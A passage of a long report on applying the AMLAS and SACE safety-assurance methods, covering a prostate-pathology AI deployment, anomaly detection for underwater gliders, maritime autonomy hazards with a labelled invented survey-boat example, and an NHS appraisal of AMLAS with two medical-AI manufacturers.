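Almost every control in the safety case eventually depends on the pathologist. The FDA took a similar view, saying that a qualified pathologist who also considers the clinical information can mitigate the risk of false results, according to RAPS's *FDA OKs new pathology AI software, launches AI-enabled device database*. This control is plausible, but how well it works depends on whether pathologists keep looking as carefully as they did before they used the AI.

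One case from the study suggests how pathologists' behaviour can change. The man with the small Grade Group 1 cancer was one of the five whose care might have been affected. His pathologist had noticed the area, thought it was probably benign and considered ordering an extra stain, but locked the report as benign without it, knowing that Paige's result would follow. Paige flagged the area, and the stain then supported a diagnosis of cancer. Browning and colleagues say that the pathologist would have ordered the stain if Paige had not been in use. The case therefore counts as a success for the AI, although the initial report was wrong partly because the AI was there. If Paige had missed the area, the cancer might have gone unreported.

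Pathologists may not notice such changes in themselves. In the final survey, only one of eight agreed that Paige might reduce requests for extra stains, even though requests had fallen at every site. Three were concerned that Paige might influence their grading, and three were not. The overall distribution of grades did not change significantly at any site, which is evidence against a large shift, but grades could still have changed in individual cases.

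Jia and colleagues recognise that pathologists can rely too much on Paige, or ignore its correct results because they consider the system limited. They see the AI button as a way to encourage independent judgement, because Paige's results stay hidden until the pathologist clicks it. But a pathologist can click it before looking at the slide. Locking a report before seeing Paige's results, as in the third phase, is a stronger safeguard, but it takes more time, and the study's time savings came from the concurrent read. A compromise would be to require a locked opinion on a random sample of cases, which would show how often pathologists and Paige disagree without slowing every case.

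### Monitoring and a second stage of approval

Jia and colleagues name the lack of operational data as the main limitation of their analysis, because without it they could not calculate how often each hazard occurred or how often pathologists corrected it. Articulate Pro has since provided some of this data, but Browning and colleagues did not systematically record technical failures such as AI downtime. They excluded 14 cases because of problems with the AI platform, which gives some idea of how often H8 occurs. They report no rate for mismatched patients or misplaced markers.

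In University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), Clare Verrill, who led the study, calls the study vital evidence that the NHS can introduce the technology safely and effectively. The study provides good evidence that specialist hospitals can integrate Paige and that it can save work. Its evidence on safety is weaker because it did not follow patients' long-term outcomes or independently recheck the cases in which neither Paige nor the pathologist found anything suspicious.

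At least two of the hospitals are adopting Paige for routine use, so they could still collect this evidence. Jia and colleagues propose recording the frequency and consequences of every hazard, the reasons for disagreements, and changes in the incoming images that might make the model less accurate. Regular audits would compare pathologists' diagnoses with Paige's.

Reviewing cases that both Paige and the pathologist had cleared would be particularly useful. By the 3/n rule used for the stop signs, 300 such cases without a missed cancer would put the miss rate below about 1%. Site A handles about 1,000 biopsies a year, and both cleared 18% of its cases in the last phase, so it would need about 20 months to collect 300. Hospitals could get an answer much sooner by pooling their results, which is a practical argument for the national surveillance that Jia and colleagues suggest.

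They also call for approval in two stages. A regulator would assess the product, as now, and a second stage would examine how a particular site uses it. One objection is that hospitals already do this. Paige had to pass internal validation, then departmental and hospital-wide reviews, before anyone could use it, and an NHS standard already requires a safety case for new health IT. Another layer would also add work for short-staffed IT departments. Jia and colleagues reply that their analysis found changes in risk that the existing checks had not addressed, and that many hospitals are still developing their procedures for AI.

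The case for a site-specific stage is strongest where sites differ. A short assessment at each hospital could check how results return to the right patient, whether pathologists see the AI's opinion before forming their own, and who will count the errors. It would not need to repeat the manufacturer's accuracy tests, since the model is identical everywhere. At the hospital in the safety case, the assessment would also have required evidence for the five undeveloped claims before routine use began.

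## Autonomous vessels: component trials, hazard analyses and expert workshops

Nobody appears to have published a complete AMLAS or SACE safety case for a vessel. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, York's successor to the programme that produced both methods, offers to help companies develop one, but its overview of the field, *Maritime*, lists three earlier projects and no finished case. In *Application of an Automotive Assurance Case Approach to Autonomous Marine Vessel Security*, Cobos, Miao and colleagues used a method from the car industry, rather than AMLAS or SACE, to argue about the security of autonomous vessels.

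The maritime evidence is more limited than the evidence from roads and hospitals. It consists mainly of a fault detector tested at sea, hazard analyses of crewless ships, and the opinions of participants in York's workshops.

### Detecting faults in underwater gliders

The fault detector comes from ALADDIN, a University College London and National Oceanography Centre project on underwater gliders, which are small uncrewed vehicles that collect data in the ocean. A glider changes its buoyancy to sink and rise, and its wings turn part of this vertical movement into forward movement. It surfaces between dives and sends some of its data to a pilot on shore.

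*Autonomous detection of the loss of a wing for underwater gliders* (Anderlini, Harris and colleagues, 2020) reports that two of the National Oceanography Centre's gliders lost a wing within five years, and that the pilots found out only when they recovered the vehicles. Sharks also strike gliders, and remoras (fish that cling to larger animals) attach themselves to the vehicles. The University of York's *Assuring Long-term Autonomy through Detection and Diagnosis of Irregularities in Normal operation* explains that the need for expert pilots keeps costs high and limits how many vehicles an operator can deploy at once.

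Recorded faults are too rare to teach a model what each one looks like, so the ALADDIN team trained a model on normal operation and had it measure how unusual new data are. They used a bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN), which in its standard form has three parts. An encoder E compresses a set of sensor readings x into a short code E(x). A generator G works in the other direction and turns a random code z into artificial readings G(z). A discriminator D receives readings together with a code and estimates the probability that the readings are real. Training adjusts D to increase the following quantity, and E and G to reduce it:

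mean of log D(x, E(x)) + mean of log(1 − D(G(z), z))

If training succeeds, D can no longer distinguish the two kinds of pair, and E and G roughly reverse each other for normal data. A simple anomaly score is the difference between the original and reconstructed readings, |x − G(E(x))|. A glider with a missing wing moves in a way the network was not trained to reconstruct, so its score should be high.

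The autoencoder in SMIRK's safety cage relies on the same idea, and both it and the glider detector perform poorly on inputs that are unfamiliar but normal.

### Five staged faults off Mallorca

In July 2021 the team tested the detector on a glider off Mallorca. JERICO-S3's *TA Project Report* (2023), written for the European programme that provided the glider, describes the test. The network had learned from earlier deployments in the archives of the British Oceanographic Data Centre and SOCIB, the Spanish observatory that operated the glider. Travel restrictions kept the London team at home, so SOCIB's staff repeatedly recovered the glider, changed something and put it back in the water:

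| Change to the glider | Anomaly score |
|---|---|
| None; dives at a pitch angle of 30°, then 18° | High, although the glider was behaving normally |
| None; dives at 26° | No false alarm reported |
| Starboard wing removed | High |
| Starboard wing restored, port wing removed | High, about the same |
| Both wings restored, three 15.5-gram weights moved from right to left | Fairly high |
| Battery in the wrong position | Fairly high |
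| Battery control reset, four weights fewer than at the start | Fairly high |

Yang, Lembke and colleagues (2023), in *General Anomaly Detection of Underwater Gliders Validated by Large-scale Deployment Datasets*, tested an anomaly detector on data from American gliders. They analysed anomalies in the full record, which is available only after a glider is recovered, and compared them with the pilots' logs. They then simulated live detection using only the reduced data that a glider sends ashore after each dive. The paper notes that these data may contain less information, but the simulation is realistic because a pilot can act on them while the glider is still at sea.

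JERICO-S3 concludes that the detector correctly identified all the simulated faults, but it reports only anomaly scores, with no detection or false-alarm rates. Five detections in five independent trials would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 45%, by the calculation used for the stop signs. These trials were not independent, because they all used one glider on one deployment. The battery fault also seems to have occurred while the weights were misplaced, so the test does not show whether the detector would have noticed that fault alone.

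The false alarms are more informative, because they show that the network treated two ordinary settings as faults when the training data contained no dives at 30° or 18°. The University of York presents the detector's need for only normal, unlabelled data as an advantage, and this does save a lot of work. But the data have to include every normal way of operating the vehicle. In AMLAS terms this is a completeness requirement, and a team could have written it down before the test by listing the pitch angles that pilots use. JERICO-S3 proposes to solve the problem with data augmentation, which creates modified copies of existing data.

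At the start, the glider also had a slow leak in a valve of its buoyancy system, a small error in the sensor that measures salinity, temperature and depth, and unusually high energy consumption. A pilot might want help with gradual faults like these, but the team could not complete the validation for them because no earlier deployment in the training data had the same failures.

False alarms matter because the tool is supposed to let pilots supervise more vehicles. Suppose one pilot supervises 20 gliders that each surface six times a day, which makes 120 checks a day. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about one false alarm a day, and a rate of 10% would produce twelve. A pilot who gets twelve a day will probably start to ignore them. A usable ML safety requirement would therefore limit both the number of false alarms per pilot and the number of dives before the detector reports a lost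 wing.

### From detecting a fault to naming it

A pilot also needs to know what is wrong, because a glider that has lost a wing needs to be recovered, while one caught in a strong current may only need a new course. Training a model to identify the fault requires labelled examples, but almost all recorded dives are healthy. A model that classified every dive as healthy would be right nearly every time, so high accuracy would not show that a model can identify faults.

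The ALADDIN team found that models trained on known faults diagnosed them well if the new vehicle operated very much like those in the training data, but generalised poorly to other types of vehicle, so the team developed another model, MASNet. JERICO-S3's summary says that the Mallorca test validated the methods for both detection and diagnosis, but its technical section describes the diagnosis system as still in development. It is therefore safer to treat the test as evidence only for detection.

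The National Oceanography Centre has since built ALADDIN's tools into the system it uses to control its vehicles. Records from that system could eventually provide the number of alarms, missed faults and healthy dives over several years, which the Mallorca test could not. Operators could collect this data faster by pooling their records, as long as they describe faults in the same way. The vocabulary for healthy and abnormal behaviour that ALADDIN defined at the start would help them do so.

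The University of York's guidance *2.2.4.1 Verification of sensing requirements* uses the project's Mallorca test as its example of how to check that a system can sense what it needs to, and suggests that developers could adapt the method to other robots. The test supports one part of a safety argument, but a SACE case for a glider would also need to cover what the pilot does after an alarm and whether a damaged glider at the surface endangers anyone else.

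### Boundaries and liability

York funded two other maritime demonstrators. The university lists one as "Boundaries of autonomy" (BOAUT), a title that fits SACE's stage for operation outside the ODD. The list includes no vessel, scenario or results, so BOAUT provides no evidence on whether developers can carry out that stage.

The other project, at Swansea University, covered regulation and liability in autonomous shipping. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy seems to list it as "Regulation of remote control centres", and offers a report on the legal barriers to remote-controlled and autonomous ships in British waters. Legal duties affect what a safety case has to contain. For example, if the law holds a person on shore responsible for a ship's course, the safety case has to show that this person receives enough information in time to change course.

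### Collision rules without numbers

The road-sign example started from a careful human driver and derived a limit for each video frame. A ship's developers would have trouble with the first step because the rules they must follow leave much to the judgement of the people on board.

Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, when two motor vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. The other must hold its course and speed. It may act once it becomes apparent that the first vessel is not giving way, and must act once the first can no longer prevent a collision by acting alone. The rules set no distance or time for this. They also require action "in ample time" and with regard to good seamanship.

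An experienced officer judges these moments from the type of ship, the depth of the water and how the other vessel has behaved so far, but software needs thresholds. If it waits until a ferry is 200 metres away, it may be too late for either vessel to turn. Turning away from a dinghy at two kilometres may confuse a skipper who was about to give way and expected it to hold its course. This is an unusually severe case of the "semantic gap" that Hawkins and colleagues describe in AMLAS.

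There is also no agreed target for the overall risk. In a doctoral thesis at York, *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, Twomey (2025) points out that the rules of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, do not clearly define acceptable levels of safety. SACE takes a definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, so a shipping company would have to supply its own and persuade each national regulator to accept it.

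Comparing autonomous vessels with conventional ships is an obvious substitute, but it can mislead. As Twomey says, a ship without a crew cannot injure its crew, while the broader claim that autonomy makes shipping safer remains unverified. A company could therefore report fewer injuries on its own ships even if they collided with fishing boats more often. It would be better to compare the risk to other people separately.

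### The shore as part of the system

Twomey's main argument is that the analysis should extend beyond the ship. He uses the term Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure for everything, physical and digital, that supports a vessel's autonomous or remotely controlled functions. This includes the remote operations centre, where people on shore watch or steer the vessel.

His four use cases are the operation of navigation lights, anchoring, a fire in a remote operations centre and a loss of situational awareness. The first two are routine jobs on a crewed ship, where somebody on board can notice a failed lamp and replace it. On a ship without a crew, the designers have to provide a sensor that detects the failure, a spare lamp and a rule for what to do if both lamps fail, because other crews use the lights to judge which way the ship is heading.

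The fire in the control centre leaves the ship in working order, but the ship may lose the people who control it. Twomey adapts principles from Britain's nuclear regulator and arranges protection in five layers. The first prevents departures from normal operation, and the second detects and controls them. The third consists of engineered safety features, the fourth limits the consequences, and the fifth is emergency response. For this fire, the layers might be, in order, fireproof equipment, a smoke alarm, an automatic transfer to a second centre, a ship that can hold its position unaided, and a coastguard who warns other traffic.

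A fire at the control centre could also disable every ship it controls. SACE applies to one system at a time, so ten separate safety cases could each rely on the same backup operator, who can take over only one ship. A company that controls several vessels from one centre would need to analyse the whole fleet as well.

In port, a harbour authority may give instructions by voice radio, which someone must hear, understand and pass on to the vessel. Twomey warns that relying on national rules may lead to conflicting requirements, because these systems can cross national borders. He wants hazard analysis to continue after design, throughout a system's life, and to cover emergencies and foreseeable abnormal events.

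Other tools for finding hazards include the risk-based assessment tool for autonomous ships that DNV developed under a contract from the European Maritime Safety Agency. DNV is a classification society, which sets technical standards for ships and checks that they comply. Analysts using the tool work through hazards, the measures that mitigate them, the remaining risk and further controls. The tool includes a model of a ship's mission, a tree of its functions and a list of verbs for describing them. A SACE team could use these to check whether it had overlooked a function, such as mooring or listening to the radio.

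### Is AMLAS demanding enough for ships?

Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025) write in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy* that AMLAS, York's method for machine learning, is still evolving and is not yet tailored to the highest levels of assurance. They also say it concentrates on failures specific to machine learning, such as those caused by poor data, and pays less attention to systematic risks across the life of a system.

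Barker and colleagues work for a safety engineering company and propose to build on IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. It assigns each safety function one of four safety integrity levels, and higher levels require more evidence. Traditional standards like this assume predictable software, so they combine it with IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that adds methods for artificial intelligence. The report sorts systems by how much the AI influences a safety function and how far existing standards can cover the AI. A trained camera system would typically fall into the class that existing standards only partly cover.

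The criticism about integrity levels is fair. AMLAS calls for more independent verification when the risk is higher, but it has no scale linking levels of risk to amounts of evidence. The objection about systematic risks is weaker, because SACE covers many of them and York intends the two methods to be used together.

Even with integrity levels, the evidence would be hard to obtain. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level in IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/n rule, a team that relied on testing alone would need 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years with one vessel. Twomey notes that the industry has little historical data on crewless vessels. Most of the argument would have to come from the design, such as an independent radar that can stop the vessel when the camera fails.

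Barker and colleagues see their method as a source of evidence for the AI part of a safety case, not as a replacement for safety cases. Its stages (collecting data, training a model, producing outputs) overlap with those of AMLAS, so a team could probably use much of the same material for both.

They also describe a more basic obstacle, which is that the IMO, the industry, Lloyd's Register and DNV all use different scales of autonomy, and a vessel may change its level several times on one voyage. A safety case that describes a vessel only as "fully autonomous" is therefore hard to interpret. It should state who or what controls each function at each point of the voyage. So far, developers have mostly obtained approval case by case, within narrow operating limits. In 2025, Barker and colleagues expected a mandatory international code by 2032.

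### SACE applied to a small survey boat

Small boats are a sensible place to start, but the Society of Maritime Industries, a British trade body, reports that the current workboat code requires full certification even for uncrewed survey vessels under seven metres. Its members say this makes operations commercially unviable and has driven some trials abroad. One official notice eases the requirements somewhat, but only for boats up to 4.5 metres. The trade body has an interest in lighter rules, but length is a crude measure of a boat's danger, and a short safety case could show more directly which restrictions a small boat needs.

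The following example uses an invented boat and invented numbers to show what three of the SACE stages would involve. The boat is five metres long, travels at four knots and maps the seabed beside a harbour channel. It steers itself along parallel lines and avoids other craft, while an operator watches from the shore.

The first stage defines the operating context. For each condition, the team should also say how anyone would know that it no longer holds:

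| Condition | Limit | How the boat or operator would know |
|---|---|---|
| Area | At least 300 metres from the channel | Satellite positioning |
| Visibility | Daylight, more than one kilometre | Visibility sensor |
| Waves | Below half a metre | Motion sensor |
| Tidal current | Below one knot | Difference between speed through the water and over the ground |
| Radio link | No interruption longer than five seconds | A regular signal from the shore |
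| Operator | One person who watches only this boat | Regular confirmation at the control desk |
| Other traffic | Any, including kayaks | No limit that the team could enforce |

Two of the seven conditions concern the shore, as one would expect from Twomey's argument. The last condition is hard to guarantee. The team can choose the weather and the place, but it cannot keep kayaks away in open water, so the boat has to cope with them.

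In the second stage, the team compares the true situation with what the boat believes at each decision:

| True situation | The boat's belief | Decision | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A kayak is ahead, hidden by waves | The water is clear | Continue | The boat hits the kayak |
| A motorboat should give way, but its skipper has not seen the survey boat | The motorboat will give way | Hold course and speed | Neither turns in time |
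| A fishing boat is hauling in a rope of crab pots | Correct | Pass close behind it | The rope catches in the propeller |
| The radio link has failed and the tide is running towards the channel | Correct | Stop the motor | The boat drifts into the path of a ship |

A better camera would help only in the kayak case. In the second case, the boat detects everything correctly but misjudges another person's intentions. In the last two, it assesses the situation correctly but makes a poor decision.

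To turn such a scenario into a requirement, the team has to work out how far away the boat must detect another craft:

distance = closing speed × (time to detect + time to decide + time to turn)

Suppose detection takes 2 seconds and turning takes 15 seconds. If the software acts at once, the total is 17 seconds. If it has to refer the decision to the operator, who needs 20 seconds to understand the picture and respond, the total is 37 seconds. A motorboat approaching head-on at 20 knots closes at 24 knots, or 12.3 metres per second, so the camera must detect it at about 210 metres in the first case and 460 metres in the second. For a kayak at 3 knots, the distances are about 60 and 130 metres.

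Requiring the operator to approve the turn therefore more than doubles the range that the machine-learning component must achieve. If an AMLAS team received only the figure of 210 metres, it could build a detector that met its requirement, but the boat would still be unsafe whenever the operator had to approve the turn. The 20 seconds would be the hardest figure to defend and would have to be established through trials with operators, much as SafeSCAD had to measure how long drivers take to respond.

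### When the boat leaves its operating context

The boat needs a minimum-risk strategy for when it is outside its operating context. A road shuttle can often stop, but a boat drifts with the water once its motor stops. A one-knot current carries it about half a metre a second, so it would cover the 300 metres to the channel in just under ten minutes. If a recovery boat needs 20 minutes to arrive, the survey lines should stay more than 600 metres from the channel, or the survey boat needs another way to hold its position.

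The best way depends on what has failed. If the radio link is lost, the boat can use its motor and satellite positioning to stay where it is. If a rope is caught around the propeller, it cannot do this, and only an anchor or a greater distance would help. A single instruction such as "enter safe mode" would not distinguish between these cases.

Handing control to the operator does not always work either. If fog makes the camera unreliable, the operator gets the same grey picture as the software. The team would need a second source of information on shore, such as the harbour's radar, or would have to make the boat leave before visibility falls to the limit.

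Returning to the context also needs a rule. A weak radio link may fail and recover several times a minute, and if the boat changed mode each time, it could be unclear whether the boat or the operator was steering. The team could require a stable link for one minute and an explicit confirmation from the operator before the survey resumes. It could verify this rule by deliberately interrupting the link at the worst moments, such as just after the operator has sent a command to turn.

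### York's workshops and the work with DNV

York has tried to interest the industry in this kind of analysis. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy says that its presentation of AMLAS and SACE to an IMO working group in November 2023 was well received, and that several sectors, including maritime, are gradually adopting the methods. The centre later held a launch event for the maritime sector in London. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Confidence in autonomous systems key to wide-scale adoption in the maritime industry* reports that the organisations at the event were highly engaged.

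The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Navigating Towards Autonomy* (2024) reports that, in a survey at a later workshop, typical confidence in the development of safety assurance for autonomous systems had risen within six months from "not at all confident" to "somewhat confident". This is encouraging for York but weak evidence about the methods. People who attend a workshop on assurance are likely to be more interested in it than their colleagues, and the shift could reflect a different group of attendees rather than anyone changing their mind. The survey also measured confidence in how assurance is developing, not the safety of any particular vessel.

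*Institute hosts workshop on future of maritime autonomous systems* (2026), published in March by York's Institute for Safe Autonomy, reported that the workshop had more than 50 participants from industry, universities and government. The National Oceanography Centre, ALADDIN's partner, spoke about its underwater missions, and Kongsberg and L3Harris discussed the practical difficulties of deployment. Other sessions covered underwater communication and navigation. An underwater vehicle cannot use satellite positioning while submerged, so its safety case has to account for how far its estimated position drifts between surfacings.

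The most promising plan for a maritime safety case is "A Star to Steer By", a four-year project described in DNV's *New partnership significant step towards safety assurance in Maritime Autonomy*. Under a £750,000 agreement, York and DNV will identify safety requirements for AI-based navigation and turn them into assurance case patterns. York's team, which includes Ibrahim Habli and Colin Paterson, will test the patterns on AI-based navigation systems, both individually and within their wider surroundings. AMLAS and SACE divide the work in the same way.

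DNV will check that the requirements are practical for shipowners and acceptable to regulators. Its review is valuable because it also certifies ships, and its surveyors know what evidence a shipyard can provide. But York's researchers will both write the patterns and run the tests, so the patterns would still need an outside trial like SMIRK's, in which a shipbuilder or a supplier of navigation systems completes a safety case from the published guidance.

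## What manufacturers and project teams said about using the methods

In 2022 NHS Digital, which then ran information technology for the health service in England, asked two manufacturers of medical AI how AMLAS compared with their own practice. The project teams for York's demonstrators have also given their opinions. One of them, the ASSIST team, set out to write a safety case for an AI that listens to emergency calls in Wales, but spent most of the two-year project negotiating access to the recordings. These accounts help show how practical the methods are, but they contain almost no evidence about whether the products are safe.

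### Six hours of workshops

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) describe NHS Digital's appraisal in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*. They chose two companies that had deployed their products or were ready to do so, and call them Manufacturers A and B. The products match those of Kheiron Medical Technologies and Health Navigator, whose staff co-wrote the paper. Kheiron's software acts as the second reader of a mammogram and helps decide whether to recall the patient. Health Navigator predicts which patients are most likely to need unplanned care, and its own employees then coach them.

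Each company took part in three one-hour online workshops and answered some questions in writing. The workshops allowed about ten minutes for each of the 17 activities in AMLAS. The researchers quoted statements from the guidance and asked about them. For example, they asked whether the company agreed that AMLAS takes "a sensible approach to verification", which is easy to answer with yes. Neither company worked through AMLAS on its own product, so the appraisal can show where the method differs from the companies' practice, but not how much work it would take to remove those differences.

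| AMLAS stage | What the companies already did | What was missing or in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Considered how the software's decisions affect the clinical pathway | Both judged safety mostly by performance scores |
| Requirements | Set performance targets and rules for unreadable images or missing data | Neither derived the targets from system safety requirements |
| Data management | Kept some data apart from the training data | No explicit requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
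| Model learning | Trained and tested models repeatedly, and discussed trade-offs | No development log that served a safety purpose |
| Verification | Tested on data the model had not seen | Where to find more data, and how to hide it from the developers |
| Deployment | Kheiron froze its model, monitored it and involved clinicians | Who does what at a hospital, and how to handle later changes |

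Laher and colleagues conclude that AMLAS is appropriate for healthcare if it comes with supplementary guidance. The University of York goes further on its page about SAFR, the project that included the appraisal, concluding that AMLAS "aligns closely with actual practice". This is true of the ordinary steps of machine learning, such as dividing the data and testing the model. But the companies did not link hazards to requirements and requirements to data, which is the main thing AMLAS adds.

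### High scores and safe products

Kheiron told the researchers that it was hard to separate better performance from better safety, because a model that makes more accurate decisions is safer. It added that the safety of the whole system depends on more than the model's scores, and that it addressed the other factors through its deployment methods and workflows. At each site it checks the recall rate, the cancer detection rate, sensitivity and specificity.

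Laher and colleagues warn that such scores can mislead if they combine different types of patient. Suppose one cancer in ten occurs in women with very dense breast tissue, and the software finds 60% of those cancers and 93% of the others. Its overall sensitivity would be about 90%, which could meet the target even though the software missed 40% of the cancers in women with very dense tissue.

Health Navigator's targets raise a similar problem. The company wanted an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.80. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who later needs unplanned care than to one who does not. At 0.80, the model ranks one in five such pairs the wrong way round. The number of patients the company misses depends on the score at which it offers coaching, and the AUC does not determine that score.

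Health Navigator also wanted no false negatives for extreme events such as deaths. A model can achieve this by flagging everyone, so the target needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. The target is also hard to verify. If the test data contained 30 deaths and the model flagged all of them, the 3/n rule used for the stop signs would still allow a miss rate of up to 10%.

When asked about robustness, Kheiron said its tool does not process images it cannot read. This is sensible, but it does not help if the tool accepts a slightly blurred mammogram and misreads it.

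Laher and colleagues sometimes seem generous in finding agreement with AMLAS. For example, Health Navigator trains its model on 75% of the data and keeps 25% for "validation and reporting purposes". If the developers use that 25% to choose between models, none of the data remains hidden from them for verification.

Kheiron runs its model on data from each new site and recalibrates it if necessary. Recalibration changes how many cancers the software misses, even if it changes only the score at which the software recommends a recall. The company would then need more data from the same site to verify the adjusted model.

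### Logs, scarce data and clinicians' time

The companies had few practical objections, and the main one was about AMLAS's logs. Workshop participants thought software should fill in most of them. Software can record settings, data versions and test results, but someone still has to write down the reasons for the developers' choices.

Health Navigator said that machine-learning engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as extra work that takes them away from their core role. It proposed a shorter log. A project owner would map out the process, the engineers would mark the steps that most affect the model's performance, and the team would record only changes to those steps.

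This would save time, but a change that barely affects the average score can still be dangerous, as with SMIRK's safety cage. Laher and colleagues suggest linking the marked steps to the safety requirements, which would make the short log much more useful.

Health Navigator also called it "tricky" to withhold verification data from the developers, because additional data might be difficult to obtain. Everyone in the workshops agreed that clinicians should ideally take part throughout, but that their time can be hard to get. Laher and colleagues therefore expect companies to involve clinicians selectively or to create dedicated roles for them.

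The appraisal records no complaint that AMLAS leaves open how much evidence is enough. The closest is Laher and colleagues' own call for more thought about how specific metrics translate into safety. Teams discover that a threshold is hard to justify only when they have to justify one, so the companies might have objected more strongly if they had tried to write a safety case.

The most important gap in AMLAS concerned hospitals that deploy a product they did not build. AMLAS is written for developers and makes them largely responsible for safe deployment. This suits Health Navigator, which runs its own service, but Kheiron has to install its software at many screening sites. Kheiron was preparing a safety case under DCB0129, the NHS safety standard for manufacturers of health IT. It had told hospitals to complete DCB0160, the matching standard for organisations that use health IT.

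A hospital cannot do this well unless it knows what the manufacturer assumed. For example, the manufacturer's argument may depend on a radiologist reading every mammogram independently of the software. If the hospital lets the radiologist see the software's answer first, it undermines that argument, even though the software has not changed. Laher and colleagues found AMLAS flexible enough to include the hospital, although AMLAS does not do so explicitly. They also wanted monitoring and modification added as stages, because the deployment stage does not cover them in enough detail.

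### What the NHS added

According to the University of York, the SAFR project considered whether healthcare needed its own version of AMLAS and decided that a supplement would be enough. That supplement, NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, is meant for manufacturers to read alongside AMLAS. Three of its additions respond directly to the appraisal.

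A table in the guidance lists six points where clinicians should contribute, including the description of the clinical pathway, the ML safety requirements, the check on the data and the test of the integrated system. This helps a company that can get only a few days of a doctor's time. However, the table lists nothing under model learning, although choosing a model can mean accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, which is partly a clinical decision. The guidance does say elsewhere that the balance between sensitivity and specificity needs a clinical justification.

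The guidance also requires manufacturers to set a safety requirement for data drift, a change in the incoming data after training. The appraisal had left open which of AMLAS's four data headings should cover drift. NHS Digital avoids the question by treating drift as a requirement on the model, set in stage two and met in stage six. Manufacturers must still decide what to measure, such as the share of mammograms the software flags each month, and how large a change should trigger a review. A small error in the guidance could confuse a team, because the summary table and the text refer to different parts of the AMLAS argument as the place to show that the requirement is met.

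Under the deployment guidance, manufacturers and hospitals must divide responsibilities clearly and agree on how to monitor the model and who will manage changes. A manufacturer that claims it can integrate and monitor its product without the hospital's input should be asked for clear evidence. This rule is useful, but the document is for manufacturers, so hospitals still have no AMLAS guidance written for them. The University of York reports that the SAFR team later refined "deployment patterns" to support organisations that adopt AI.

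The guidance does not address the request to automate the logs, and it provides no solution for scarce verification data. It adds possible requirements, such as explainability, which may increase the paperwork.

It is unclear whether NHS Digital's guidance is still current. NHS Digital became part of NHS England on 1 February 2023, and a copy of the guidance saved in July 2026 shows that it was last edited the next day. It therefore predates the 2025 version of AMLAS, and some of its references to numbered activities may no longer match. Manufacturers can still use the advice, but they should check with NHS England before treating it as current policy.

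### The criticism that assurance looks too narrowly at technology

A product can pass every test of its model and still fail because of how people use it. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, argue that safety assurance often neglects this. They reviewed 22 of York's demonstrators to find projects that had taken a human-centred approach, and judged where such an approach would have helped the others.

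Preston and colleagues use "human-centred" to mean studying how people, tasks, tools and organisations affect each other, with the AI as only one part of the system. They found that some projects used the term more loosely. SafeSCAD, for example, called its system for predicting drivers' responses human-centred, and it involved users in the evaluation. Preston and colleagues argue that predicting what a driver will do is different from studying the whole system in which the driver works.

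The most common human-centred activity was consulting people. ALADDIN, the underwater glider project, assembled a panel to discuss transparency, data needs and cooperation between people and AI. A project on robots for assisted living surveyed medical staff, caregivers and potential users. Preston and colleagues want projects to consult both future users and other interested parties, such as regulators, because the two groups know different things.

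They also point to problems when people supervise a machine instead of doing the work themselves. An operator on shore who watches several ships may lose skills, have too much to follow, or lose track of what one ship is doing. A project team working on robots that physically assist patients surveyed health workers' training needs in response to the change in roles.

The review's strongest claim, that only ASSIST used a method to understand the wider work system, seems too strict. The review's table describes a medication management project as concerned with the clinical system rather than the technology. The review also reports that TIGARS, the project on adapting engineering practice to autonomous vehicles, used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which models interactions between people and technology. Yet Preston and colleagues say TIGARS would have benefited from an analysis of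 the work system.

Their method makes such judgements hard to check. They describe it in a few sentences and give no criteria for deciding whether a project counts as human-centred. The judgement that a project "could have benefitted" is also hard to disprove. For some fruit-picking robots, they say the team may have missed hazards but do not identify one.

Other studies support the criticism better. For example, no test of the model could have revealed that pathologists using Paige would order fewer extra stains. Preston and colleagues also note that the AI Clinician project, which applied AMLAS, could have examined the wider work system at several stages but did not. The later experiment with 38 intensive-care doctors addresses part of that criticism.

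### Why some counts give 22 projects and others 26

Preston and colleagues write that the programme supported 22 demonstrators, but the University of York counts 26. The difference is in healthcare, where York lists eleven projects and Preston and colleagues list seven. The four that appear only on York's list are "Human factors in AI", "Autonomous incidents", "Trustworthy Assurance for Autonomous Systems" and "Human-Centred Explainability".

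Preston and colleagues do not explain why they left these projects out. It may be because the projects were not developing a technology, since the review covers projects that "focused on developing" AI, robots and autonomous systems. But judging by their titles, at least two of the four were about people, so leaving them out makes the programme look more focused on technology than it was.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy has also published a review of all 26 projects, which its *Assuring autonomy for the benefit of all* describes as a compilation. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy (CfAA) publishes Demonstrator Project Review* puts the total investment at more than £5.5 million, or an average of about £210,000 per project. It says the projects have influenced ideas about safety assurance around the world and helped organisations make evidence-based decisions.

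The announcement gives no example of an organisation that changed a decision because of a demonstrator. The foundation paid for the programme, so its praise needs such examples to support it. The NHS guidance is a better example of influence, because anyone can compare it with the appraisal and see which points NHS Digital adopted.

### ASSIST: an AI that listens to emergency calls

ASSIST concerned cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute of delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by about 10%, and call handlers fail to recognise about a quarter of cases. Copenhagen's emergency service had piloted an AI that the Danish company Corti developed to help call handlers. Nigel Rees, head of research at the Welsh Ambulance Service, heard colleagues from Copenhagen present their work at a conference and wanted to know whether the AI would be safe in Wales.

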